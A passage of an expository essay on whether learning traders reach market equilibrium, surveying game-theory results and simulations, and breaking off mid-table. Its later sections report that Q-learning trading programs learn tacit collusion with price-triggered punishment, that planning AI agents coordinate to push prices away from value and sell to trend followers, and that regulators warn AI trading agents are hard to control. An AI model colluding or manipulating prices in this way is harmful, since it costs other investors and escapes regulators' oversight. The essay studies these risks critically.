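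Four funds with the same habit never settle. Their equilibrium is for each to sell 65% on the first day. If they start at 70%, they go to 57.5%, then 76%, then 48%, and the swings grow until the funds alternate between selling everything on the first day and selling only an eighth. The first-day price then alternates between 76 and 97. The funds overreact because each one offsets what the other three did, and they all do this at once. They would settle if each moved only a quarter of the way to its best response every week. This raises the question of whether some adjustment rule works in every game.

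### Adjusting without knowing other people's payoffs

Under an *uncoupled* rule, a trader's adjustments may depend on what everyone is doing and on the trader's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. This seems reasonable for a market, where people can see orders and prices but not why others want to trade. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if only games with a single equilibrium are considered. The theorem assumes that strategies change smoothly and that the changes depend only on the current state of play.

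One of their examples, put in market terms, has three traders who each choose between the morning and the afternoon. The first wants to avoid the second, the second wants to avoid the third, and the third wants to avoid the first. In the only equilibrium, each trades in the morning with probability 50%. If the third trader's payoffs change slightly, so that avoiding the first is worth a little more at one time of day, the third will randomise only if the first trades in the morning with probability, say, 51%. In the new equilibrium, the first trader does so, and the other two still trade in the morning with probability 50%.

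The first trader's own payoffs haven't changed, and an uncoupled rule can't respond to the change in the third trader's payoffs. To reach the new equilibrium, the rule must leave the first trader at 51% when the others are at 50%. It must then do the same in the original game, where 51% is a mistake. So only the others' reactions can correct a trader's error. Hart and Mas-Colell show that these reactions can't be enough, because the growth rates of the different patterns of error add up to zero. If some patterns shrink, another must grow.

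Mixed equilibria like this one are the hardest to learn. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) explains that several well-studied kinds of uncoupled rule reliably settle only at *strict* equilibria, where each player has one pure strategy that is better than the rest. In the original block sale, the same two funds can therefore learn that one of them goes first, but any small error drives them away from the mixed equilibrium. This is a problem for models in which traders must be unpredictable, such as Kühn and Lorenz's version of insider trading.

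Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), relax the theorem's conditions by allowing random experiments and a memory of the last two rounds, and find uncoupled rules that reach a pure equilibrium whenever there is one. Under these rules, a trader keeps playing an action if it is a best response and otherwise tries one at random. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows that rules that track extra information about past play can also reach mixed equilibria that ordinary rules can't.

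Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, consider all learning rules, uncoupled or not. In two-player games without exact coincidences in the payoffs, one rule that always works is to pick an equilibrium and move straight toward it, but following this rule requires computing the equilibrium first. In seventy years of trying, nobody has found a rule that always reaches an equilibrium and takes little calculation at each step. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule exists unless PPAD problems are easy, but they also show that the usual methods of proof are unlikely to settle the question.

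### How much traders would have to reveal

Finding an equilibrium by trial and error can take a very long time. If each trader has two choices, 20 traders have about a million possible combinations of choices, and 100 traders have about $10^{30}$.

*The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) showed that in some games, no method lets players find an exact equilibrium quickly if each starts out knowing only their own payoffs. In the worst case, the amount of information they must exchange grows exponentially with the number of players. In a repeated game, players communicate only through their actions, and each round reveals very little, so the number of rounds grows exponentially too. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) extended this result to approximate equilibria, including those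 that let a small fraction of the players do whatever they like.

Unlike the results about computing an equilibrium, these results don't depend on unproved assumptions. They hold even for players with unlimited computing power, because the players still lack information. But checking a proposed equilibrium is easy, since each player only has to say whether they could do better by changing strategy.

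The theorem shows that $n$ players may need at least $2^{cn}$ rounds, where $c$ is some fixed number. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* illustrates this with 100 people choosing restaurants, and puts the number of rounds they would need at about $2^{100}$, far more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. Because $c$ could be tiny, the theorem gives no useful figure for 100 people.

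Babichenko and Rubinstein's theorem also concerns general games. Learning an equilibrium, like computing one, is a much smaller problem when traders respond only to totals, because they have much less to tell one another. In the demand-schedule game, for example, a starting holding and a dislike of risk describe a trader completely. The theorem therefore rules out a general argument that traders learn a market's equilibrium, but not arguments about particular markets.

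### What learning does deliver

Learning is much better at reaching a weaker kind of equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Imagine a mediator who picks a combination of strategies at random, using probabilities $\rho$ that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which strategy to use. This is a *correlated equilibrium* if nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey. For every player $i$, recommended strategy $s_i$ and alternative $s_i'$,

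$$\sum_{s_{-i}}\rho(s_i,s_{-i})\,\big[u_i(s_i,s_{-i})-u_i(s_i',s_{-i})\big]\ge 0.$$

A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent of one another. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) gives a traffic light as an example of recommendations that depend on each other. A driver who sees green knows that the cross traffic sees red, so both drivers do best to obey.

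The public coin toss in the block sale was a correlated equilibrium, and private advice makes others possible. Suppose the mediator tells both funds to sell today 60% of the time, only fund A 20% of the time and only fund B the other 20%. A fund that hears "today" knows there is a 3/4 probability that the other heard the same. At that probability, selling today and waiting pay equally well, so the fund has no reason to disobey. A fund that hears "tomorrow" knows that the other is selling today, so it should wait. Today's average price is either 91 or 94 in the Nash equilibria, but it can be anything from 90.40 to about 94.86 across all the correlated equilibria.

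Traders can reach equilibria of this kind without a mediator by tracking their *regret*, the extra amount they would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. Some simple rules, which shift probability towards strategies with better records, make average regret vanish whatever the other players do. If everyone uses such a rule, Roughgarden explains, the record of play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a still weaker kind in which nobody gains by committing to one strategy before hearing the mediator's advice. With $m$ strategies per player, getting within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds proportional to $(\log m)/\varepsilon^2$, so going from 10 strategies to 10,000 only quadruples the number of rounds. Other fairly simple rules reach a correlated equilibrium.

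But it is only the record as a whole that looks like an equilibrium. On any given day, traders may be far from best responses. An economist who relied on this kind of learning could say something about the average price over many repetitions, but not about today's. (In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies do approach a Nash equilibrium.)

Even this weaker kind of equilibrium can be slow to learn. In *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, Peng and Rubinstein (2024) found fast learning rules for games in which players act once on private information, as in Kyle's single auction. For games with long sequences of moves, like Kyle's day of many auctions, they proved that learning can take far more rounds, assuming PPAD problems are hard enough.

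### Play that never settles

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011, final version 2013), Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer studied how players learn from round to round in two-player games with randomly generated payoffs and many strategies. The players followed a standard model from behavioural economics, in which people favour strategies that have done well and gradually forget old results. In some games the strategies settled down, and in others they cycled or moved chaotically. Some of the chaos was so complicated that play was effectively random.

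*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) found that irregular play becomes more likely with more players, and when players remember more and respond more strongly to past success. Players cycled or moved chaotically in competitive games, but had many possible resting points when their interests were aligned. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that chaos is possible even when two players have two strategies each.

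Counting equilibria and cycles helps explain why complicated and competitive games are hard to learn. If two players take turns switching to a best response, they must end up either at a pure equilibrium or in a cycle. When all the payoffs are independent random numbers, a game has one pure equilibrium on average, however many strategies there are. But the average number of cycles rises from 1/8 when each player has two strategies to about 1.35 when each has 50. If one player's gain is the other's loss, pure equilibria are rare. With ten strategies each, only about one game in 9,200 has one, and in all the others the players cycle forever.

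Marco Pangallo and co-authors showed in 2019 that these cycles predict when learning fails. According to the summary in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022), this held for six well-known learning methods in games with random payoffs.

Real markets aren't random games, so these results don't establish how often traders fail to settle into an equilibrium. A trader who noticed a regular cycle would try to profit from it, which would tend to break it up. Chaotic play is harder to exploit, so it could last longer.

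### When everyone wants to be in the minority

Many trades are profitable only if few other people make them, as in Evans and Prokopenko's market-entry game. Brian Arthur posed an earlier version of this problem in 1994, in which a hundred people like going to the El Farol bar in Santa Fe only if fewer than 60 of them go. Arthur simulated people with different sets of forecasting rules, each of whom used whichever of their own rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance soon averaged about 60 but kept fluctuating.

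In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the puzzle into the *minority game*. An odd number of traders, say 101, each choose to buy or sell, and the smaller side wins. Each trader gets two random rules, each of which assigns a choice to every possible pattern of recent results, and follows the rule with the better record.

If the rules are based on the last two results, there are four possible patterns and only 16 possible rules, so about 12 traders hold any given rule. When a rule has a good record, most of its holders follow it, end up on the crowded side and lose. They then abandon it together, so the numbers on the two sides vary more than if everyone tossed a coin. If the rules are based on the last five results, there are about four billion possible rules. Traders then seldom move together, and the two sides are more evenly balanced than if everyone tossed a coin. With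 much longer patterns, the split is close to what coin tosses would produce.

Any split into 50 and 51 is a Nash equilibrium, because a trader who left the larger side would make the other side the larger one. The game has an enormous number of these equilibria, but the traders don't settle at one, partly because they judge each rule as if their own choice had no effect on which side won.

In *Statistical mechanics of asset markets with private information* (2001), Berg, Marsili and colleagues use methods from statistical physics to show that the same mistake determines where learning leads in a model of asset prices. Each trader gets a private signal about which of many states has occurred and decides how much money to invest before seeing the price. The price is the total invested divided by the number of shares, as at Shapley and Shubik's trading posts. After each round, traders invest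 more on a given signal if investing slightly more would have increased their profit. Naive traders, who ignore their own effect on the price, reach a competitive equilibrium, while sophisticated traders, who account for it, reach a Nash equilibrium.

Naive traders settle because each adjustment, on average, lowers the total squared gap between prices and returns. Sophisticated traders settle for the same reason, except that the quantity lowered also includes a penalty for large investments.

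The two equilibria differ here even in a large market, where no trader has much effect on the price, because the number of states grows along with the number of traders. As both grow, the value of each trader's signal shrinks as fast as the trader's price impact. With enough traders for each state, naive learners bring prices exactly into line with returns, but sophisticated learners don't bring them fully into line because they allow for their price impact.

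### Paying for a good forecast

William Brock and Cars Hommes published a model in 1998 in which traders choose between two ways of forecasting. Let $x_t$ be the gap between the price and fundamental value. One forecast says that the price will return to fundamental value, and costs $C$ per period in research. The other is a free trend rule, which says that the next gap will be $g$ times the last one. If a fraction $n_t$ of the traders use the trend rule and the interest rate is $r$, then

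$$x_t=\frac{n_t\,g}{1+r}\,x_{t-1}.$$

Traders move towards whichever forecast has recently been more profitable. When the price is close to fundamental value, the two forecasts lead to nearly the same trades, so their profits differ only by the cost of research, $C$. The fraction of traders using the trend rule is then $1/(1+e^{-\beta C})$, where $\beta$ measures how readily traders switch.

If $g=1.2$, $r=10\%$, $C=1$ and $\beta=1$, then 73% of the traders use the trend rule, and the gap shrinks by about 20% each period. If $\beta$ is 3 instead, 95% use it, and the gap grows by about 4% each period. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.4, even a price that starts very close to fundamental value moves away from it, because too few traders will pay for research that seems useless.

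The gap can't keep growing. With these numbers it never grows faster than 9% a period, and someone who holds an overpriced share needs the gap to grow by 10% to do as well as a bank deposit. Trend followers therefore lose money, and their losses rise with the square of the gap. Once the losses exceed the cost of research, traders switch back to the fundamental forecast and push the price towards fundamental value, where research again seems a waste of money. The price settles at a wrong value if $\beta$ is only slightly above 2.4, but if $\beta$ is much higher it keeps rising and falling and can become chaotic. Grossman and Stiglitz's traders face the same problem with paying for information, but they adjust instantly and correctly, so their market stays in equilibrium.

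*Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (Bouchaud and Challet, 2016) reviews evidence for and against the model. Surveys find that investors expect trends to continue. But trading records show that individuals mostly buy after prices fall and sell after they rise, and that investors rarely change their style. Trend following also seems to have been profitable in most periods since 1800, whereas in the model it loses money as a gap grows. So the trend rule fits investors' stated expectations better than their trades, and investors may switch less readily than the model requires.

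### Learning too fast

Traders can also choose how often to revise their methods. Joshi, Parker and Bedau (2002), in *Financial Markets can be at Sub-Optimal Equilibria*, studied this choice in the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market, a computer simulation of 25 traders who each have 100 forecasting rules. Some rules compare the price with fundamental value, and others look for trends in past prices. At regular intervals, a procedure modelled on evolution replaces a trader's weakest rules with variations on the successful ones.

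Joshi and colleagues gave all but one of the traders the same interval between revisions and looked for the interval that made the remaining trader richest. When the others revised more often than every 100 periods, that trader did best by revising less often than they did, and when they revised less often, by revising more often. Matching the others was best only when they revised every 100 periods, so that interval is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of how fast to learn.

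All the traders would have been richer if everyone had revised their rules only once every 1,000 periods or more. Frequent revision encourages trend rules, which make prices more volatile and everyone's forecasts worse. But when the others are slow, a faster trader can profit from short-lived patterns that they miss, so slow revision doesn't last. The speed of learning can thus be in equilibrium while prices are volatile and traders keep replacing their rules.

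The evidence is fairly thin. Joshi and colleagues tried six speeds for the other traders, with about half a dozen runs for each combination. Each trader's speed was fixed during a run, so the study doesn't show whether traders would find the equilibrium themselves.

### Whether markets select good traders

Another argument doesn't require any trader to learn. Traders with inaccurate beliefs lose money to traders with accurate ones, who eventually own nearly everything, so their beliefs set the price. Economists often attribute this argument to Milton Friedman, but Blume and Easley (2006) say in *The Market Organism* that this attribution is wrong.

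In Blume and Easley's simplest example, a security pays \$1 if some event happens in the next period. Traders all save the same share of their wealth and divide their bets in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. The price then equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. After each result, each trader's share of the wealth changes exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probability that the trader's beliefs are correct. The price therefore changes as a Bayesian learner's forecast would, even though no individual trader learns.

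But the market can settle on the wrong price. Suppose the event has a 60% chance, one trader believes 55%, the other believes 70%, and they start with equal wealth. The price starts at 62.5 cents. If the event happens in exactly 60% of periods, the better forecaster gains steadily, and the price passes through the correct 60 cents after about 40 periods and then keeps falling towards 55. This happens because the traders' errors partly cancel, and the worse forecaster's belief affects the price less as he loses wealth. Selection is also slow, because results vary by chance. It takes about 1,300 periods before the better forecaster has a 98% chance of being the richer of the two.

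More generally, a trader survives only if no other trader has a higher value of

$$\log\delta_i-\sum_s\rho_s\log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho^i_s},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the trader's discount factor (higher means more patient), $\rho_s$ is the true probability of outcome $s$ and $\rho^i_s$ is the trader's belief. The sum measures how wrong the beliefs are. In the example it is about 0.005 for the better forecaster and 0.023 for the worse one. If their discount factors were 0.96 and 0.98, the worse forecaster's patience would outweigh the errors, and the price would end up at 70 cents. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

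This result requires a security for every possible outcome and an economy whose total resources stay within fixed limits. It also assumes that traders invest their own money, whereas Tiger Management's clients could withdraw theirs. Because the traders take prices as given, selection at best supports competitive prices. It doesn't favour traders who play best responses to one another.

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, also let the traders learn. Some use Bayes' rule to update their confidence in a list of possible models of the market. Others use a no-regret rule, which needs no such list. Easley and colleagues prove that a trader survives if and only if their total regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's. If a Bayesian's list includes the true model, their total regret stays bounded on average. A good no-regret learner's total regret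 grows very slowly, but even that growth eventually drives the learner out of the market. If it grows like half the logarithm of the number of periods, the learner's wealth relative to the Bayesian's falls to about 1% after 10,000 periods.

Bayesians lose to no-regret learners just as surely, and much faster, if the true model isn't on their list, however close the nearest one is. They also lose if they make small random errors in updating. Nobody has a complete list of models of the stock market, so the case where the true model is missing seems more realistic than the case where it is listed. Easley and colleagues propose a compromise: a trader starts as a Bayesian and switches to a no-regret rule after falling too far behind it.

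### Staying close in a changing market

Defenders of equilibrium can drop the claim of exact convergence and argue only that a market stays near an approximate equilibrium if conditions change slowly enough. Hart and Mas-Colell mention uncoupled rules, due to Dean Foster and Peyton Young, that keep play close to equilibrium most of the time, although play repeatedly moves away from it.

For example, the four funds might each move a quarter of the way to their best response every week, while changing conditions raise the equilibrium amount sold on the first day by 1% of a block per week. The funds would then lag about 1.6% of a block behind the equilibrium. None could gain more than about 0.013 by deviating, although the first-day price would be wrong by about 0.38.

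The funds stay this close only because they learn much faster than conditions change. Bouchaud and Challet point out that learning gets harder as profit shrinks relative to the noise. If a strategy's average annual profit is half as large as its standard deviation, it takes about 16 years of results to put that average two standard errors above zero. If the ratio is a tenth, it takes 400 years. A fund that splits up large orders gets useful feedback from thousands of trades a month, so it may well stay close to a best response. An investor who judges what companies will be worth in ten years gets very little feedback, and the economy may change before the investor has learned much from it.

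## What trading algorithms learn to do

An observer can't easily check whether a human trader is playing a best response, because the observer sees what the trader did but not what the trader would have done at other prices. A simple learning algorithm stores its whole strategy in a table that researchers can read. They can also force the algorithm to make a different trade and watch how the other algorithms react. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) does this with algorithms that trade on private information in a version of Kyle's market. The algorithms traded less and earned more than they would in the equilibrium of a single auction.

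### Two traders with the same information

In each period a new asset trades once and then pays its value. As in Kyle's model, there are noise traders and a market maker. There are also two informed traders who know the value. Another group of investors ignores news and buys when the price is below the asset's average value and sells when it is above. If this group is large, it absorbs most orders, and the price rises in proportion to the total order. If it is small, the market maker sets the price much as in Kyle's model.

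In the main simulations, the group is large, and each extra share bought raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average and there is no noise trading. The *one-shot equilibrium* is the Nash equilibrium when the traders meet only once. In a *cartel*, the traders choose orders that maximise their combined profit.

| | Shares each buys | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
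| One-shot equilibrium | 167 and 167 | 55.6 and 55.6 |
| Cartel | 125 and 125 | 62.5 and 62.5 |
| One trader breaks the cartel | 188 and 125 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

Both traders would prefer the cartel to the one-shot equilibrium, but each would gain by breaking it.

Dou and colleagues give the traders' decisions to *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps an estimate $Q(s,x)$ of what it will earn in the long run by placing order $x$ in situation $s$. The situation consists of the current value and the previous period's price and value. A program usually places the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as time goes on. If the order earns a profit of $\pi$ and leads to situation $s'$, the program changes its estimate to

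$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the weight on the future, set at 0.95, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which old results lose weight. In the main simulations $\alpha$ is 0.01, so a result loses half its weight after 69 more trials of the same order in the same situation. The table has 46,500 entries. The programs don't communicate, and they start with no information about how the market works or whether another trader exists.

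Dou and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times, ending each run once neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. With little noise trading, the programs earned about 10% more than in the one-shot equilibrium, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a cartel would have made. Nearly all of this extra profit came from the investors who ignore news. Prices were also less informative about the asset's value, because the programs traded less on their information.

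### Punishment triggered by prices

The one-shot equilibrium may be the wrong benchmark, because the programs trade against each other repeatedly. In a repeated game, a strategy can depend on what happened before. Suppose the opportunity in the table recurs every period. Each trader buys 125 shares as long as the last price was moderate, but if the price is too high, both buy 167 in each of the next two periods. A trader who breaks this arrangement gains 7.8 once, then loses 6.9 in each of those two periods. Neither trader gains by deviating, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

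This equilibrium is also *subgame perfect*, meaning the strategies remain best responses after any history, including one that calls for punishment. The threat of punishment is credible because buying 167 shares is the best response to 167. But buying 167 shares in every period is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so saying only that the traders are "in equilibrium" doesn't specify which of the two they will play.

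Noise makes collusion harder to sustain, since a high price may come from a noise trader's order rather than a rival's. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that firms can still collude by punishing one another whenever the price crosses a threshold, though they will sometimes punish an innocent rival. Dou and colleagues prove that informed traders can do the same if there is little noise trading and the group that ignores news is large.

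The programs seem to learn something very similar. When Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order, the programs didn't react. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about the same burst of heavier trading in the next period, and the burst had mostly faded a period later. Dou and colleagues also forced one program to trade more for a single period. That program profited at the other's expense, but then both traded heavily and earned less than usual. When the programs no longer had access to the previous price, their extra profit disappeared.

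Early on, while both programs trade mostly at random, each estimates that large orders will earn the most in every situation. Both therefore place large orders, prices become extreme, and profits are low. Because a large order after a moderate price leads to this unprofitable situation, the programs gradually lower their estimate of what it will earn, until a small order has the higher estimate. Once both switch to small orders after moderate prices, their profits rise and they keep doing it. They still place large orders after an extreme price, and these now work as a punishment, even though neither program arrived at this by reasoning that its rival might punish it.

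This is only roughly an equilibrium of the repeated game. Numerical tests suggest that no small change of strategy would be more profitable, but the programs' strategies aren't fully subgame perfect. Emilio Calvano and co-authors had earlier found similar behaviour in programs that set prices for competing sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that those programs reached a Nash equilibrium in the situations that arose in about half of their runs, but rarely reached a subgame perfect one. The paper also questions whether the punishments that sellers' programs learn are what keeps prices high.

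### Learning too much from bad luck

With heavy noise trading, the programs still earn more than in the one-shot equilibrium, but they don't punish each other. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more for a period, that program made a profit and then went back to its usual order, and the other program never reacted.

The programs hold back here because of a bias in how they learn. If a program tries a large order just as noise traders happen to push the price against it, it makes a big loss, lowers its estimate of that order's profit, and stops placing it. It then seldom gets the chance to correct the estimate. If it had been lucky instead, it would have kept placing the order until its luck averaged out. As a result, only the estimates that are too low persist, and this affects large orders most because their profits vary most. Both programs end up trading too cautiously,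 which happens to benefit them both.

Price-triggered punishment appears when there is little noise trading and the group that ignores news is large. Otherwise, the learning bias takes over. When that group is small, informed traders must hide their orders from the market maker, so the price contains too much noise to show whether a rival traded heavily.

The biased programs are in a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each program's profit estimates are accurate for the orders it places but may be wrong for orders it no longer tries. This need not be a Nash equilibrium of either the one-shot or the repeated game, because a trader who knew the true profits might do better with a larger order. Dou and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the programs different rates of forgetting. A program that forgets slowly averages over more results and is less biased. The table shows one program's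 extra profit under heavy noise trading, where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium and 1 is an equal share of a cartel's profit.

| | Rival forgets quickly (α = 0.1) | Rival forgets slowly (α = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| **Program forgets quickly** | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Program forgets slowly** | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A program that forgets slowly earns more, whatever the rival does. If two firms each chose a program once, the only Nash equilibrium would be for both to choose that one, and most of the extra profit would disappear.

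### Is this collusion, and would it happen in a real market?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves say there is no agreement, communication or intent. They instead define collusion as earning more than in the one-shot equilibrium while passing up short-term gains that would come at other traders' expense. Brown has a point about ordinary usage, and the definition wouldn't settle a legal case. But the programs hold back more than traders do in the one-shot equilibrium, which already includes informed traders' usual caution about their price impact.

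Training time is a more serious problem. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during American market hours, that would take from about three years to more than 8,000. In a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang doubts that real traders would train for so long or have enough data, and notes that market conditions would keep changing. A firm could train its program in a simulation, but it would have to simulate its rivals correctly. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, which is a fair answer, but the work doesn't show that programs would learn to collude while conditions change.

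In the main simulations, both traders use the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues defend this choice by saying that firms may well buy similar systems, and that substantial extra profits remain when the settings differ. They also argue that firms would avoid a race to build better algorithms because it would leave everyone with little profit. In simulations where the programs learned their own rate of forgetting, they could settle on forgetting quickly. Such restraint requires the same traders to keep facing each other, and a newcomer with a better algorithm would have no reason to hold back.

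The model also fixes the number of informed traders. In the example, a third trader facing a cartel would do best to buy 125 shares and would earn about 31, compared with 14 if the other two were playing the one-shot equilibrium. The cartel members' profits would fall by half. Collusion therefore attracts competitors, unless the information is hard to get. Dou and colleagues find that, with little noise trading, collusion weakens as the number of traders rises beyond four, but they don't model the decision to enter.

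Other kinds of traders show similar caution. Colliard (2025) describes market makers that use Q-learning to set quotes in a market like Glosten and Milgrom's. According to Yang, these programs don't undercut one another the way competition requires. In Yang's own simulations of a currency attack, Q-learning speculators attacked less often, and so were less likely to cause a crisis.

But other algorithms may behave differently. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports a pricing game in which Q-learning programs reach collusive prices, while programs using two standard no-regret rules reach the competitive Nash equilibrium. It also proves that some other no-regret programs can reach arbitrarily high prices. So a no-regret rule doesn't guarantee competitive prices, and collusion among Q-learning programs is weak evidence that a particular fund's programs would collude.

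### Programs that plan ahead

Q-learning programs react to the last price. In later work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji study programs that plan by anticipating how today's trades will change tomorrow's opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* adds trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and traders who would correct wrong prices but have limited means to do so. Informed traders may then together push the price away from fundamental value and sell to the trend followers.

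Suppose informed traders push a price from 100 to 102, paying 101 on average. Trend followers notice the rise and push the price to 106. The informed traders then sell at an average of 105, which takes the price down to 104, and earn 4 per share. De Long et al. (1990) described this strategy for human traders. A group of traders also has to stay coordinated, since each would like to sell before the others. Goldstein (2026) reports that planning programs learn to coordinate on such price paths without human help.

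This would create bubbles even though the informed traders all know the asset's value. How often it could happen depends on how many trend followers there are. In the trading records that Bouchaud and Challet review, individual investors mostly buy after prices fall, so the exploited trend followers would probably have to be funds or other programs.

### Language models in laboratory markets

A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of markets, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about them, including about bubbles. Researchers have begun to test language models in the experiments that economists run on people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) and other early studies, models produced fewer or smaller bubbles than people did. Results from 2026 are more mixed.

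Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market that Cars Hommes and co-authors had run with people in 2008. Six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earn more if their forecasts are accurate. The price is

$$p=\frac{\text{average forecast of the next price}+3}{1.05},$$

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. Fundamental value is 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, but if everyone forecasts 300, the price is about 289. High forecasts therefore largely justify themselves. Saxena and colleagues call it a bubble if the price stays above 300 for at least three periods.

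| All six participants are | Average overpricing | Markets with a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 617% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 325% | 100% |
| People | 240% | 83% |
| o3 | 142% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 0% |

Judged by average overpricing, 12 of the 15 models stayed closer to fundamental value than people did. The comparison is rough because there were only six markets with human traders and only six for some of the models. Models of middling ability were the most likely to produce bubbles. They could extrapolate a trend but didn't work out the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when Saxena and colleagues turned off its step-by-step reasoning.

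The models that forecast the rational expectations equilibrium of 60 every time did not keep doing so in markets with other models. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini-3-Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it started at 60 and soon began to follow the trend. This was sensible because if five participants forecast 300 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 250, and an earlier forecast of 60 for that price earns nothing. Gemini-3-Flash predicted the others' forecasts and earned more than they did, though less than half of the maximum. It also made price swings larger. In markets with six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own, about half the runs had a bubble.

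In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had language models place orders in a market based on Vernon Smith's bubble experiments, with a constant fundamental value of 14. The models put too much weight on recent price changes and tended to sell shares that had gained while keeping those that had lost, as many people do. During bubbles, some wrote that they planned to profit from the rising price and sell before it fell. Instructions that discouraged these habits made bubbles smaller, and instructions that encouraged them made bubbles larger.

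A language model can trade closer to fundamental value than people do, but whether it does depends on the model, its instructions and who else is trading. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved efficient results partly because their errors were independent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market that works well with random traders may not work well when traders' errors are correlated.

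### When people can't anticipate the other traders

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI traders may create *asymmetric understanding*, in which AI agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may be unable to understand the agents' decision rules or reliably predict what they will do. Economic theory usually assumes this problem away. In models of private information, traders know different facts but share a description of what might happen in the market, what each trader can do, and what would follow. For example, a market maker who doesn't know an insider's news still understands what the insider is trying to do.

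This removes the assumption that everyone understands the game and can work out how others act on their information. A Nash equilibrium may still exist, but people could no longer reason their way to it. They also couldn't infer much from prices without knowing how the agents' orders depended on their information.

A market maker might still be able to set prices from experience alone. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, the market maker doesn't know how the programs trade. It sets the price by comparing asset values with orders over the last 10,000 periods. A human market maker could do the same with agents that nobody understands, as long as the agents kept behaving the same way. If they changed their methods faster than data accumulated, past orders would be a poor guide.

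Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative scenario to prepare for, and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks. The scenario fits some agents better than others. Language models learn from human writing, and the ones in Ouyang and Sui's experiment gave reasons consistent with their forecasts and trades. A Q-learning table is easy to read, but you can't tell from its entries why a large order after an extreme price is a punishment, so Dou and colleagues had to find that out by experiment.

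### How much agents trade today

Learning algorithms already do some narrow trading jobs. Dou and colleagues note that American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. But traders told Risk.net in November 2026 that agents that decide for themselves what to buy and sell were still far away, as St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*. They pointed to the danger of agents going rogue and to the value of human relationships.

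Regulators are preparing for such agents anyway. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same month, warns that AI agents are becoming more sophisticated and that recent incidents show how hard they are to control, individually and in groups. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee behind the Bank's report, warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The evidence that trading agents would collude, however, still comes mainly from simulations.

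## Whether an observer can tell that a market is in equilibrium

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the traders on an exchange are playing a Nash equilibrium. If it knows everyone's strategies and payoffs, it can calculate the answer. If it has only a record of orders, it has to guess what the traders wanted and knew. If it has only prices, it may not be able to tell.

### Checking strategies when payoffs are known

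Two sellers each own a share that is worth 100 to them, and each offers it at 101, 102 or 103. One buyer is sure to come and takes the cheaper offer, or picks at random if the offers are equal. A second buyer comes with 30% probability and takes the remaining share. The table shows a seller's expected profit.

| | Rival offers 101 | Rival offers 102 | Rival offers 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller offers 101** | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
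| **Seller offers 102** | 0.60 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
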